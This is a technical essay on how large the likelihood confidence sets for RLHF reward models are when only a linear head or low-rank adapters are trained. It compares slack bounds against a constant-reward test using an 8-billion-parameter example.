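# Confidence sets for reward models when only the fine-tuned part is counted

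## What makes a confidence set for a reward model informative?

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses such a model, is a common way to adapt a language model to people's preferences. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit the reward model, a pretrained language model that outputs a single number, to thousands of these comparisons. They then train another language model, the policy, to write responses that score highly.

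A finite set of comparisons never fully determines the reward. Many reward functions explain the recorded choices about equally well but can give very different scores to responses that no annotator has read. A confidence set contains every reward function that remains plausible given the data. A developer can look for a policy that does well under every function in the set, and that policy will also do well under the true reward, provided the set contains it. This is practical only when the set is small, because hardly any policy does well under every function in a large set.

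The size of a confidence set depends on how many candidate functions the developer allowed at the start. A large language model has billions of adjustable weights, and if every setting of them counts as a candidate, the set is enormous. But fine-tuning starts from one fixed pretrained model and often trains only a small part of it. The class of functions that such training can reach is far smaller, though whether it is small enough for the confidence set to support any guarantee is an open question.

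### Comparisons, likelihood and slack

The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Let r⋆(x, a) be the true reward of response a to prompt x. An annotator then prefers a to b with probability

σ(r⋆(x, a) − r⋆(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) sets out the problem in this form for language models, with a fixed dataset of N records that each hold a prompt, two responses and a verdict. The chance of each verdict depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the data cannot determine the overall level of the reward, or any part of it that depends on the prompt alone.

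For a candidate reward r, the log-likelihood L(r) is the sum, over all N comparisons, of the logarithm of the probability that r gives to the choice the annotator made. The maximum-likelihood estimate r̂ is the candidate with the highest L. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build their confidence set directly from this quantity. From a class G of candidate rewards they keep every member that fits nearly as well as the best one:

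R(D) = { r in G : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ }.

This is the likelihood confidence set. The allowed shortfall ζ is the slack, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. If a reward falls one nat short, the observed choices are e ≈ 2.7 times less probable under it than under r̂.

The slack ζ must be large enough for the set to contain r⋆, which will usually fit the data a little worse than r̂ because r̂ was chosen for its fit to those data, and part of that fit is luck. For a single wrong candidate fixed before the data arrive, the ratio of its likelihood to that of the true reward is exactly one when averaged over all the datasets that could have occurred. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the candidate's log-likelihood rarely exceeds that of the true reward by more than log(1/δ) nats. With M candidates, there are M chances for this to happen,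 so the slack has to rise to log(M/δ) to keep the total probability at most δ.

An infinite class needs a different count, since most of its members are nearly identical to others. The covering number at accuracy ε is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of one of them. Zhan and colleagues use the bracketing number 𝒩(ε) instead. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below and one above, at most ε apart, and 𝒩(ε) is the smallest number of brackets such that the preference probabilities of every reward in the class lie inside one of them. For choices with two outcomes, the covering and bracketing numbers are of the same order. The proof sets ε = 1/N, because an error of 1/N on each of N comparisons adds up to only about one nat. The logarithm of either number is the capacity term.

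Zhan and colleagues state the slack as ζ = c·log(𝒩(1/N)/δ) and leave the constant c unspecified. Following the steps of their proof gives

ζ = log 𝒩(1/N) + log(1/δ) + log(2e),

so c is close to 1 for any large class. At δ = 0.05 the last two terms together cost 4.7 nats, and the capacity term supplies all the rest. Classical statistics offers a comparison. In a regular model with d parameters and ample data, as *Universal Inference* (2019) recalls, twice the log-likelihood gap between the best fit and the truth follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so the gap averages half a nat per parameter.

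Other proofs give much larger constants. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, study a learner that chooses each new pair based on earlier answers, and they require a set that contains the true reward in all rounds simultaneously. For rewards between −S and S, their slack is 5/2 plus 60(2S + 1) times a logarithm of the covering number over δ. At S = 5 the multiplier is 660. A class that seems to give an informative set with c = 1 can give an uninformative one with a published constant that large. The figures below use c = 1, the most favourable case.

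### The guarantee and its factors

To get from a set of rewards to a decision, Zhan and colleagues pick the policy with the best worst case. Write J(π; r) for the average reward of policy π when r is the reward, and fix a reference policy, for instance the one that wrote one side of the recorded comparisons. The pessimistic value of π is

V(π) = the minimum, over r in R(D), of J(π; r) − J(ref; r),

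and the algorithm returns the policy π̂ with the highest V. Subtracting the reference is necessary because the data fix only differences. The search is computationally hard in general, and the paper suggests replacing the constraint on r with a penalty so that ordinary gradient methods apply. The same ingredients appear in current work: *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for deciding which comparisons to request, builds a set around the maximum-likelihood estimate, discards policies with poor pessimistic values, and queries the pair of remaining policies on which the surviving rewards disagree most.

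The theorem assumes that every reward in the class lies between 0 and r_max and that r⋆ belongs to the class. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall of π̂ against any target policy π_tar satisfies

J(π_tar; r⋆) − J(π̂; r⋆) ≤ C · κ · √( c′ · log(𝒩(1/N)/δ) / N ),

where c′ is another unspecified constant. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

The factor κ comes from the link function. It is one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve on the range of possible reward differences. Comparisons are used to estimate probabilities, and where the curve is nearly flat, a small error in probability corresponds to a large error in reward. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H) for the Bradley-Terry model when differences can reach H. That is about 5 for H = 1 and about 150 for H = 5. Ben Yahmed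 and colleagues, whose rewards run from −5 to 5 and so can differ by 10, put it above 22,000. Their analysis moves κ from the leading term of the error to a lower-order one, which suggests that much of this factor comes from the method of proof.

C is the coverage coefficient. For a candidate r, let e(a, b) be its error on the difference in reward between responses a and b. The proof first shows that every r in the confidence set has a small mean squared error on the comparison data. A policy, however, may write quite different responses. C is the largest value, over all r in the class, of

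(mean of e when a comes from π_tar and b from the reference) / √(mean of e² on the comparison data),

or zero if that is negative. If the target is the reference policy itself, C is zero, and the theorem reduces to the statement that π̂ does no worse than the reference. If the class contains every possible function and the reference is one of the two policies that wrote the data, C can reach the square root of the largest ratio between the target's probability of a response and that of the other policy. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Zhan and colleagues prove that when this ratio may be as large as K, there are problems on which every algorithm falls short by an amount of order √((K − 1)/N), or of order K − 1 if that is smaller.

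The remaining condition, realizability, requires that r⋆ belong to G. It does not appear in the bound, but without it the set may exclude r⋆ and the guarantee no longer holds.

The class G therefore enters the bound twice. It sets the capacity term, which determines how many nats of misfit the set must tolerate. The supremum in C is also taken over G, and this determines how much a tolerated reward can vary away from the data. Enlarging G can only raise the capacity term and C, and shrinking it can only lower them as long as r⋆ stays in G.

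### The constant-reward test

The bound contains unspecified constants and a worst-case κ, so it can be useless even when the set is informative. Examining the set itself is a more direct test. If r⋆ lies in R(D), the true improvement of a policy π over the reference is at least V(π), so a positive V(π) is a certified improvement. But if R(D) contains a constant reward, one that gives every response the same score, then J(π; r) − J(ref; r) is zero under that reward for every π. V(π) is the minimum of this difference over the set, so V(π) ≤ 0 for every policy. The reference policy attains V = 0, so the best certified improvement is zero, and a developer who trusts only the confidence set may as well keep the reference policy.

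Most classes do contain a constant reward, since setting the final layer's weights to zero produces one. Whether it survives is simple to compute. A constant reward treats each comparison as a coin toss and has log-likelihood −N·log 2. Let h be the average log-loss of the best fit, that is −L(r̂)/N. The constant reward stays in the set exactly when

ζ ≥ N · (log 2 − h).

The set excludes the constant reward only if the best fit beats a coin toss by more than ζ/N nats per comparison. Since h cannot fall below zero, a slack of ζ = N·log 2 keeps the constant reward in the set however well the model fits.

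Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a confidence set to be informative. A class rich enough to memorize the data contains a reward that reproduces the annotators' choices on the recorded responses and is flat on all others. This reward fits at least as well as r̂, so no choice of slack removes it. For a policy that seldom repeats a recorded response, including it makes the set about as uninformative as including a constant reward would.

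The same function limits how much a better choice of slack can help. *Universal Inference* constructs a confidence set by splitting the data, fitting a model on one half and comparing likelihoods on the other. In the version in *Gaussian Universal Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2021), the set keeps every parameter whose likelihood on the second half is less than a factor of 1/α below that of the fitted model. At α = 0.05 this is a slack of 3 nats whatever the size of the class, and the guarantee holds in finite samples. A constant reward would fail this test against any decent reward model. But the set still ranges over the whole class, and a reward that memorizes the second half and is flat elsewhere passes easily.

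### A running example

Suppose a developer has 62,000 comparisons and a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so it represents each token by 4,096 numbers at every layer. The dataset size is realistic, since Wu and Sun cite about 30,000 instances of human feedback for InstructGPT, an early language model trained this way.

Here N·log 2 is about 43,000 nats, and a slack that large is always useless. The more relevant limit depends on the fit, and we assume an average log-loss of 0.50 from here on. A model would score this if it gave four-to-one odds on every pair and were right four times in five.

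| Average log-loss of the best fit | Slack at which a constant reward survives (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 (perfect fit) | 43,000 |
| 0.30 | 24,400 |
| 0.50 (assumed value) | 12,000 |
| 0.60 | 5,800 |
| 0.65 | 2,700 |

So the capacity term must stay below roughly 12,000 nats. With the multiplier of 660 from Ben Yahmed and colleagues, that limit would leave 18 nats for the covering number and the confidence level together.

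When every weight is counted, the usual way to measure the size of a class is to lay a grid over the possible values of the weights, fine enough that moving each weight to the nearest grid point changes the output by at most η. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) uses such a grid to bound the log covering number by the number of parameters times log(2·M·Λ/η), where M is the largest permitted weight and Λ measures how strongly the output reacts to a change in the weights. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of the same form for its own architecture. Even at one nat per weight, the bound for 8 billion weights is 8 billion nats, more than 180,000 times the slack at which a constant reward stays in the confidence set even if another reward model fits the data perfectly.

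The theorem's bound is more demanding than the constant-reward test. With c′ and C set to 1 and rewards running from 0 to 1, the bound drops below 1, the full range of the reward, only when log(𝒩/δ) is under N/κ², about 2,400 nats. If rewards run from 0 to 5, the bound drops below 5 only when log(𝒩/δ) is under about 69 nats. Between 69 and 12,000 nats, the confidence set may exclude a constant reward even though the theorem's bound is larger than the reward's full range.

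Dropping the confidence set does not remove the capacity term either. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if training penalizes departures from a reference policy, as it usually does in practice, a policy trained on r̂ as it stands, without pessimism, is good enough. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons required is 6η·e^(2η+1) times a coverage coefficient times log(M/δ), divided by the permitted error, where M is the number of candidate rewards and a larger η means a weaker penalty. This result also assumes realizability. At η = 1, with perfect coverage and a permitted error of 0.1, 62,000 comparisons meet the requirement if log(M/δ) is at most about 51 nats.

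### Risk bounds are a different kind of statement

Much of the theory on large networks concerns risk bounds, which are upper limits on a trained model's expected error on new data from the same source as its training data. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) proves one for transformers that predict the next word, measuring error as log-loss on new documents. Ching and colleagues prove one for regression, using the same log covering number that would set the slack of a confidence set. Their bound is twice the error of the best function in the class, less the noise variance, plus a term that grows with the number of weights and shrinks with the number of training sequences. If no function in the class is close to the truth, the first term is large and the bound still holds, but a likelihood confidence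 set has no such term to account for the error.

The two statements also concern different responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) splits the shortfall of a learned policy into the error of r̂ on the responses of the policy it is compared with and the error of r̂ on the learned policy's own responses, minus a penalty term. Neither group of responses has to resemble the comparison data. The learned policy's own responses are the bigger problem, because the policy was optimized for high scores under r̂, and some of those scores are high by mistake. If a risk bound guarantees a mean squared error of 0.01 in reward differences, the error can still be 10 on a type of response that appears in one comparison out of 10,000, and a policy could produce that type every time.

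Risk bounds are correspondingly easy to obtain. A developer who measures a reward model's accuracy on 5,000 held-out comparisons knows its accuracy on similar comparisons to within about two percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, without counting any weights. But this measurement of one function does not limit how far another function that fits equally well might differ from it on a response outside the data, and the pessimistic value of a policy depends on that difference.

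## Is a linear head on frozen features small enough?

The simplest restricted class keeps the whole pretrained model fixed and trains a single weight vector. For a prompt x and a response a, the frozen model produces a list of d numbers, its final hidden state, which serves as the feature vector φ(x, a). The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r_θ(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩.

The weight vector θ is the linear head. In the running example d = 4,096, so training adjusts 4,096 numbers instead of 8 billion.

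Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a choice depends on θ only through the difference φ(x, a) − φ(x, b), so fitting the head is logistic regression on feature differences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this model to Springall (1973), who wrote a competitor's strength as a linear combination of known characteristics. Training a reward model for a language model often updates the features too. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) notes that this was the case for InstructGPT, but freezes the features to simplify the analysis.

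The size of the class depends on two bounds: every feature vector has length at most R, and θ has length at most B. Every reward therefore lies between −BR and BR. The figures below use BR = 10.

### Counting the linear rewards

Zhan and colleagues bound the bracketing number of this class by covering the ball of allowed weight vectors. The four steps of the argument follow, with explicit constants.

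1. If two weight vectors are at most ε₁ apart, their rewards for any response differ by at most Rε₁, and their reward differences for any pair of responses by at most 2Rε₁.
2. The logistic curve never has a slope above 1/4, so the two preference probabilities differ by at most Rε₁/2.
3. At most (1 + 2B/ε₁)^d balls of radius ε₁ cover the ball of radius B.
4. Take the preference probabilities at the centre of each small ball, and move them up and down by ε/4 for both outcomes. This gives a bracket of total width ε, which contains every reward in the small ball if ε₁ = ε/(2R).

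The result is

log 𝒩(ε) ≤ d · log(1 + 4BR/ε),

which Zhan and colleagues state as order d·log(BR/ε), without the constant.

At the accuracy ε = 1/N that their theorem uses, and with every unknown constant set to 1, the capacity term is 4,096 × log(620,000), or about 55,000 nats. Including the explicit 4 inside the logarithm raises it to about 60,000. Both figures exceed 43,000 nats, the slack at which a constant reward stays in the confidence set even when the best fit is perfect. The linear head therefore fails the test, although it has fewer than one weight for every 15 comparisons. It fails because the logarithm contributes more than 13 nats per weight, as if the data had to determine each weight to 19 binary digits. At that rate, a head would need fewer than about 900 features to stay below 12,000 nats, the limit when the best fit has an average log-loss of 0.50.

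Much of this charge is avoidable. The proof works for any accuracy ε, as long as the slack also includes the error that the brackets add up to over N comparisons, which is at most Nε nats:

ζ = log 𝒩(ε) + Nε + log(2/δ).

Setting the accuracy ε to 1/N keeps the middle term at one nat but makes the first term larger. The sum is smallest near ε = d/N, about 0.066 here, where the slack is roughly 30,000 nats, half the previous figure for the same class and guarantee. With this slack, the linear head's confidence set would exclude a constant reward if the best fit had a log-loss below 0.20, but it still doesn't at 0.50.

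### An ellipsoid around the estimate

Zhu and colleagues avoid counting functions altogether. They start from the matrix Σ, the average over the recorded comparisons of zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the two feature vectors. For two weight vectors θ and θ′, the quantity

‖θ − θ′‖_Σ = √( (θ − θ′)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ′) )

is the root-mean-square disagreement between their reward differences on the recorded pairs. The confidence set contains every permitted θ that is close to the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ in this sense:

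‖θ − θ̂‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √( κ²·(d + log(1/δ))/N + λB² ).

Here C is an unspecified constant, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible when the comparisons miss some directions. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that many comparisons cover and wide in the others.

The radius contains κ, a factor from the slope of the logistic curve, though it has no logarithm of N. Two rewards between −10 and 10 can differ by 20, which makes κ about 490 million. (The lemma as printed has BR in the exponent where its proof has 2BR; the printed version gives 22,000.) With C = 1 and λ near zero, the radius is 0.257 × κ, which is more than 100 million with the proof's κ and about 5,700 with the printed one. Two reward functions in the class can disagree by at most 40 on any pair, so in both cases the ellipsoid contains the whole class.

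Even with a tighter limit on the rewards, the confidence set would still include the zero weight vector, which is the constant reward. That vector is never further than 2BR from θ̂, and with C = 1, 62,000 comparisons and the κ from the proof, the radius exceeds 2BR for every value of BR.

The same weakness appears in the number of comparisons needed for a good policy. For the ellipsoid, Zhan and colleagues put this number at order e^(4BR)·d, ignoring its dependence on coverage and the permitted error. Their own theorem, applied to linear rewards, replaces e^(4BR) with e^(2·r_max) but adds a logarithm. If BR and r_max are both 10, e^(4BR) is about 2 × 10¹⁷ and e^(2·r_max) is about 5 × 10⁸.

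The ellipsoid does have a practical advantage. The search for the worst reward in the set, which is hard for a general class, has a closed-form solution here. Let m be the average feature vector of a policy's responses minus that of the reference policy. The pessimistic value of the policy is

⟨m, θ̂⟩ − radius × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) m‖₂.

The second term is a penalty for moving in directions that the comparisons cover poorly.

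Zhu and colleagues give an example of what this penalty prevents. One prompt has four possible responses, with true rewards −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Annotators compare the first response with the second many times, but the second with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27 per cent chance of favouring the worse response. If it does, maximum likelihood assigns a positive weight to a feature that only the first two responses share. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward then picks one of those two, whose true reward is about 1 below the best. Further comparisons of the first pair carry no information about that weight, so this policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 however many there are, whereas the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

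The same paper gives a lower bound that shows which part of the radius is necessary. For d above 6 and enough data, there are features for which every algorithm has a worst-case shortfall of at least order Λ·√(d/N), where Λ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The dependence on d is therefore unavoidable in the worst case. The construction gives each prompt its own features, so nothing learned on one prompt applies to another. Features of real text overlap heavily, and their effective dimension (the number of directions that matter) may be much smaller than d.

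### Half a nat per weight

Classical statistics gives a far smaller slack. Near the truth, the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic, and the best fit gains half the square of a standard normal variable in each of d independent directions by fitting noise. This gives the chi-squared rule of half a nat per parameter on average, known as Wilks' theorem, which holds if d stays fixed while N grows. For d = 4,096, the 95 per cent point of the chi-squared distribution is about 4,250, so the slack is half that, about 2,100 nats.

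The linear head now easily passes the constant-reward test, since 2,100 is less than a fifth of 12,000, but the confidence set is still not tight. If the fitted model gives four-to-one odds on every pair, a reward difference of 1.39, then a candidate reward model can deviate from that difference by a root-mean-square of about 0.65 and stay within the 2,100-nat limit.

A linear head is also less able to memorize the data. If the best fit has a log-loss of 0.50, no permitted weight vector comes close to reproducing every choice. This does not guarantee narrow intervals, because candidates in the set can still disagree strongly about a response whose features point away from all the recorded differences.

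The weak point is the condition that d stays fixed. In the running example d/N is 0.066, which is small but not negligible. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur, Chen and Candès, 2017) cites a result by Portnoy that extends the chi-squared approximation to growing d in regular exponential families, provided that d^(3/2)/N tends to zero. Here d^(3/2)/N is about 4.

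Sur and colleagues tested the classical approximation on synthetic data with 4,000 observations, 1,200 features and outcomes decided by coin tosses. No feature had any effect, so 5 per cent of the p-values should have fallen below 0.05, but 11 per cent did. P-values below 0.001 were more than seven times as common as they should have been. A standard small-sample adjustment, the Bartlett correction, reduced the 11 per cent only to 7 per cent.

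They then derived the correct limit when d/N approaches a constant below one half. The statistic still follows a chi-squared distribution, but scaled by a factor greater than one, found by solving two equations in two unknowns. At d/N = 0.3 the factor is about 1.5, and using it brought the share of p-values below 0.05 back to 5.0 per cent. When d/N is above one half, there is no finite estimate because some weight vector reproduces every coin toss. For a head with 4,096 weights, this happens with fewer than about 8,200 comparisons.

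Expanding the two equations for small d/N gives a factor of roughly 1 + d/N, or about 1.07 in the running example. The slack rises from about 2,100 to 2,300 nats, which does not change the conclusion.

The theorem does not strictly cover this use, because it assumes a fixed number of tested weights, while a confidence set for the whole reward tests all 4,096 together. This difference seems harmless, since the factor falls towards one as weights are removed one at a time, which should keep the overall inflation below 1.07. The other two assumptions are harder to dismiss. Sur and colleagues assume that the features are normally distributed and do not predict the outcomes at all, whereas a useful reward model needs features that predict preferences. But the factor would have to exceed 5 before the constant reward returned to the set, and in their setting it is only 1.5 with barely three observations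 per weight.

### A flexible head on the same features

The true reward may be a function of the frozen features but not a weighted sum of them. A developer can then replace the weight vector with a small neural network that takes the same features as input, but this gives up most of the reduction in the confidence set's size that came from freezing the model.

Sun and colleagues prove a risk bound for such a head. They scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that preference probabilities are a smooth function of the features, where β is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. A second number α, between 0 and 1, is larger when near-certain preferences are rarer. Apart from constants, the depth of the network and powers of log N, the expected error in the predicted probabilities shrinks as

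N^(−s/(s+d)), where s = (1 + α)β.

The number of features is in the exponent. With two derivatives and α = 1, s is 4 and the exponent is 4/4,100, or about 0.001. Raising 62,000 to the power −0.001 gives 0.99, so the data have reduced the error by one per cent. Halving the error would take about 10³⁰⁸ times as many comparisons. An exponent of one half would require s = d, which means a function with about 2,000 bounded derivatives.

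A confidence set built on this network would also be vacuous. The proof requires the number of nonzero weights to be of order N log N times the error rate. When the error rate is close to 1, the network has more weights than there are comparisons, and the log covering number grows at least in proportion to the number of weights.

Zhu and colleagues extend their ellipsoid to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the radius gains a term proportional to the largest second derivative of the reward with respect to the weights. This term does not shrink as comparisons accumulate, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

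These results cover very flexible heads, and a developer could choose a much smaller one. Wilks' theorem gives half a nat per weight, but this is only a rough guide because the theorem does not apply to neural networks, whose hidden units can be exchanged or switched off without changing the output. At that rate, 12,000 nats allow 24,000 weights. Each hidden unit connected to all 4,096 features uses about 4,100 weights, so the head could have five hidden units.

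### A guarantee for finite data

The bracketing slack holds for any features and any number of comparisons, but it is too large for the linear head. Wilks' theorem gives a small enough slack, but only as a large-sample approximation. The split-sample method of *Universal Inference* avoids both problems, with a slack of 3 nats. The developer would fit the head on 31,000 comparisons and compare likelihoods on the other 31,000. The guarantee requires only that the true reward be linear in the features.

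A linear head with 4,096 weights is also far less able than a large network to memorize the second half. If the best fit to all the data has a log-loss of 0.50, then under the half-nat approximation the half-data fit has a log-loss of about 0.60 on the other comparisons. In total, that is well over 2,000 nats better than a coin toss, and 3 nats are enough to exclude the constant reward.

Fitting on one half of the comparisons and testing on the other gives a wider confidence set than Wilks' theorem does. The set allows a total shortfall of about one nat per weight, instead of half a nat, and only half the comparisons are available to detect it. The tolerated mean squared error is therefore about four times as large, and the tolerated error in reward about twice as large.

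A smaller slack does not automatically improve the policy guarantee of Zhan and colleagues. Their proof uses the log bracketing number a second time, to convert a shortfall in likelihood into an error in preference probabilities, and reducing the slack does not change that term. A policy's pessimistic value is computed directly from the set, so it does not depend on this step.

For 4,096 weights and 62,000 comparisons, the slack can thus be 55,000, 30,000 or 2,300 nats, depending on the method of proof, and only the last is below the limit of 12,000. For a class of this size, the loose constants and logarithms in general theorems determine whether the slack exceeds the limit, so a bracketing count above the limit is weak evidence that the confidence set is uninformative.

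## How much does restricting training to low-rank adapters save?

A linear head leaves the features as pretraining made them. Developers who want to adjust the features too, without training all 8 billion weights, commonly use low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds a trained correction to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a d_out × d_in matrix, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, where the rank r is small, such as 1 or 16. The product BA has as many entries as W, but training adjusts only the r(d_in + d_out) numbers in the two factors. B usually starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one.

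### Counting the weights

The model in the running example has the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each of its 32 layers contains seven weight matrices. The attention part has two of size 4,096 × 4,096 and two that map 4,096 numbers to 1,024. The feed-forward part has three, each connecting 4,096 numbers with 14,336. The sum of d_in + d_out over the seven is 81,920, so adapters on all of them in every layer have 2.6 million weights at rank 1 and 42 million at rank 16. (This slightly overcounts, because multiplying B by an invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. The correction is r² per matrix, which is negligible here.)

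The most favourable charge for the linear head was half a nat per weight, the classical large-sample value. At that rate adapters cost the following:

| Adapted matrices | Rank | Trained weights | Slack at half a nat per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query matrix in one layer | 1 | 8,192 | 4,100 |
| All seven matrices in one layer | 1 | 81,920 | 41,000 |
| Query and value matrices in all layers | 1 | 426,000 | 213,000 |
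| All matrices in all layers | 1 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |
| All matrices in all layers | 16 | 42 million | 21 million |

With an adapter on a single query matrix, the slack stays below 12,000 nats, the limit set by the constant-reward test. With rank 1 adapters on every matrix, the slack is about 110 times that limit, even though this trains 3,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning. To stay within the limit, each trained weight would have to add no more than 0.005 nats.

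The approximation of half a nat per weight requires many more comparisons than weights, so it is invalid for most of this table. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix has 42 weights per comparison. A linear head with that many independent features could reproduce every recorded choice, and an adapter with that many weights very likely can too. The class would then contain a reward that memorizes the comparisons, and the better proof method that was enough for the linear head would not remove it.

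### Covering the low-rank updates

A covering argument gives a slack valid for any number of comparisons. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) gives this argument for a square matrix, and the same steps work for a rectangular one. We assume that the update's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most R.

1. The singular value decomposition writes any update of rank at most r as UΣVᵀ. U has r orthonormal columns of length d_out, V has r orthonormal columns of length d_in, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of r non-negative numbers whose squares add up to at most R².
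2. Read as one long list of r·d_out numbers, U has length √r. The ball-covering count used for the linear head shows that (3√r/η)^(r·d_out) candidates are enough to approximate every such U to within η. For V, the exponent is r·d_in.
3. The diagonal of Σ has only r numbers, so (3R/η′)^r candidates approximate it to within η′.
4. Set η = ε/(3R) and η′ = ε/3. Replacing U, Σ and V one after another by their nearest candidates then moves the product by at most ε/3 each time, and by at most ε in total.

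Multiplying the three counts and taking the logarithm gives

log 𝒩(ε) ≤ r(d_in + d_out + 1) · log(9R√r/ε).

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the factor in front of the logarithm is 8,193 at rank 1, compared with almost 17 million for a grid over all the entries.

The confidence set needs a cover of reward functions, so the next step is to follow an error in a matrix through the rest of the network. Suppose that moving adapted matrix j by a distance t changes the reward of any response by at most K_j·t, wherever the other adapted matrices stand within their permitted range. K_j is a Lipschitz constant. With J adapted matrices, a developer who wants the reward to be accurate to within ε can allow each of them an error of ε/(J·K_j). Replacing the matrices one at a time then adds up to a total error of at most ε, and the log covering number of the whole class is at most

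the sum over j of r(d_in,j + d_out,j + 1) · log(9RJK_j√r/ε).

The Lipschitz constant appears only inside the logarithm because it affects how fine the grid must be but not the number of dimensions. If the reward is twice as sensitive to a matrix, the grid for that matrix must be twice as fine, which adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per weight in the matrix.

However, the Lipschitz constants of deep networks can be very large. If each of 32 layers can amplify a disturbance tenfold, K_j reaches 10³² for the earliest matrices, and its logarithm adds 74 nats per weight. This added term grows only linearly with depth, because it is the logarithm of an amplification factor that grows exponentially.

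In the running example, even without amplification (R and every K_j equal to 1), a rank-1 adapter on all 224 matrices contributes a prohibitive 51 million nats. This uses the accuracy in Zhan and colleagues' theorem, which makes the logarithm about 19. The coarser grid that halved the slack of the linear head would not help here, because its accuracy was the number of weights divided by the number of comparisons. That ratio is now 42, which is too coarse to guarantee anything, since a preference probability can't be wrong by more than 1.

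### Rates for adapter training

Results on adapters usually give the rate at which the error falls as the number of examples grows, without the constants.

Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, study a variant in which one factor of each adapter keeps its random starting values and training adjusts only the other. For a loss between 0 and 1, they bound the largest gap between training error and expected error over the whole class, and they summarize the bound as being of order √(r/N). The theorem itself has the form

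gap ≤ 24 · √(qA/N) + a small term,

where q is the number of trained weights and A grows in proportion to the depth of the network. The depth comes from a covering argument like the one above. The summary keeps the rank and leaves out the width and depth, which supply most of the number. If the layout of the running example keeps the B factors fixed, q is 1.2 million at rank 1. With A set to 1, the first term drops below 1 only with more than 700 million comparisons. This is only indicative, since the theorem covers fully connected networks and not transformers.

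The paper also claims a lower bound of order 1/√N, which would make the dependence on N optimal. But the theorem as printed guarantees only that the gap exceeds 1/N, which is much weaker.

Arunan J obtains a faster rate for a single adapted d × d matrix. With n examples and updates of rank at most r, the expected loss of the best-fitting adapter exceeds that of the true function by at most order rd/n, apart from a factor of log n. This result assumes that some such update gives the true function (realizability) and that, near this update, the expected loss rises at least as fast as the square of the distance from it (local curvature). Without local curvature, the same argument gives only √(rd/n), the form of the bound for randomized adapters.

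The faster rate is another form of the half-nat rule. A rank-r update to a d × d matrix has about 2rd weights. At half a nat each, they contribute rd nats in total, or rd/n per example.

The paper's own illustration shows how little this guarantees at realistic sizes. With d = 4,096, n = 10,000 and rank 8, it gives an error of 3.2 in units of the loss, whereas a reward model that guesses at random has a log-loss of 0.69. The 3.2 also omits the constant, which is 55,296 times further factors in the proof. The theorem rounds 55,296 to 2¹⁵, which is too small because 2¹⁵ is 32,768. The example is also outside the range where such a rate can hold, because the adapter has about 65,000 weights and the paper's results on regression require n to be at least a multiple of rd.

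Its lower bound also needs correcting. According to the theorem, if the true update has rank r⋆ and the adapter is allowed a higher rank r, every method has a worst-case error of at least order rd/n. This contradicts another theorem in the paper, which shows that penalizing the sum of the singular values and then truncating the result to rank r achieves order r⋆d/n for every r above r⋆.

The result on the penalized method is the one to rely on. An adapter of rank r can represent every update of rank r⋆, so allowing a higher rank cannot make the best available method worse. The proof of the lower bound uses hard cases of rank r, so it establishes the claim only when r equals r⋆. The penalized result also agrees with the classical theory of low-rank regression, in which each observation is a weighted sum of the entries of an unknown matrix plus noise. According to Arunan J, Negahban and Wainwright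 (2011) proved a lower bound of order r⋆d/n, and penalized methods achieve that order.

The penalized method does not shrink the confidence set, though, because the set's size depends on the allowed rank r, regardless of how the developer found the best fit.

Trained adapters do far better than these rates suggest. Arunan J fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 500 examples to classify the sentiment of sentences, with seven runs at each rank. Rank 32 had the lowest validation loss, 0.27, and an accuracy of 90 per cent. At that rank, the adapters on the query and value matrices had about 1.2 million weights, or 2,400 per example. At half a nat per weight, the excess loss would be more than 1,000 nats per example.

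At rank 128 the loss rose to 0.64 and accuracy fell to 65 per cent. The paper attributes this to overfitting, but unstable training is another possible cause, since the learning rate was the same at every rank. A rank that is too small introduces an error that more data cannot remove.

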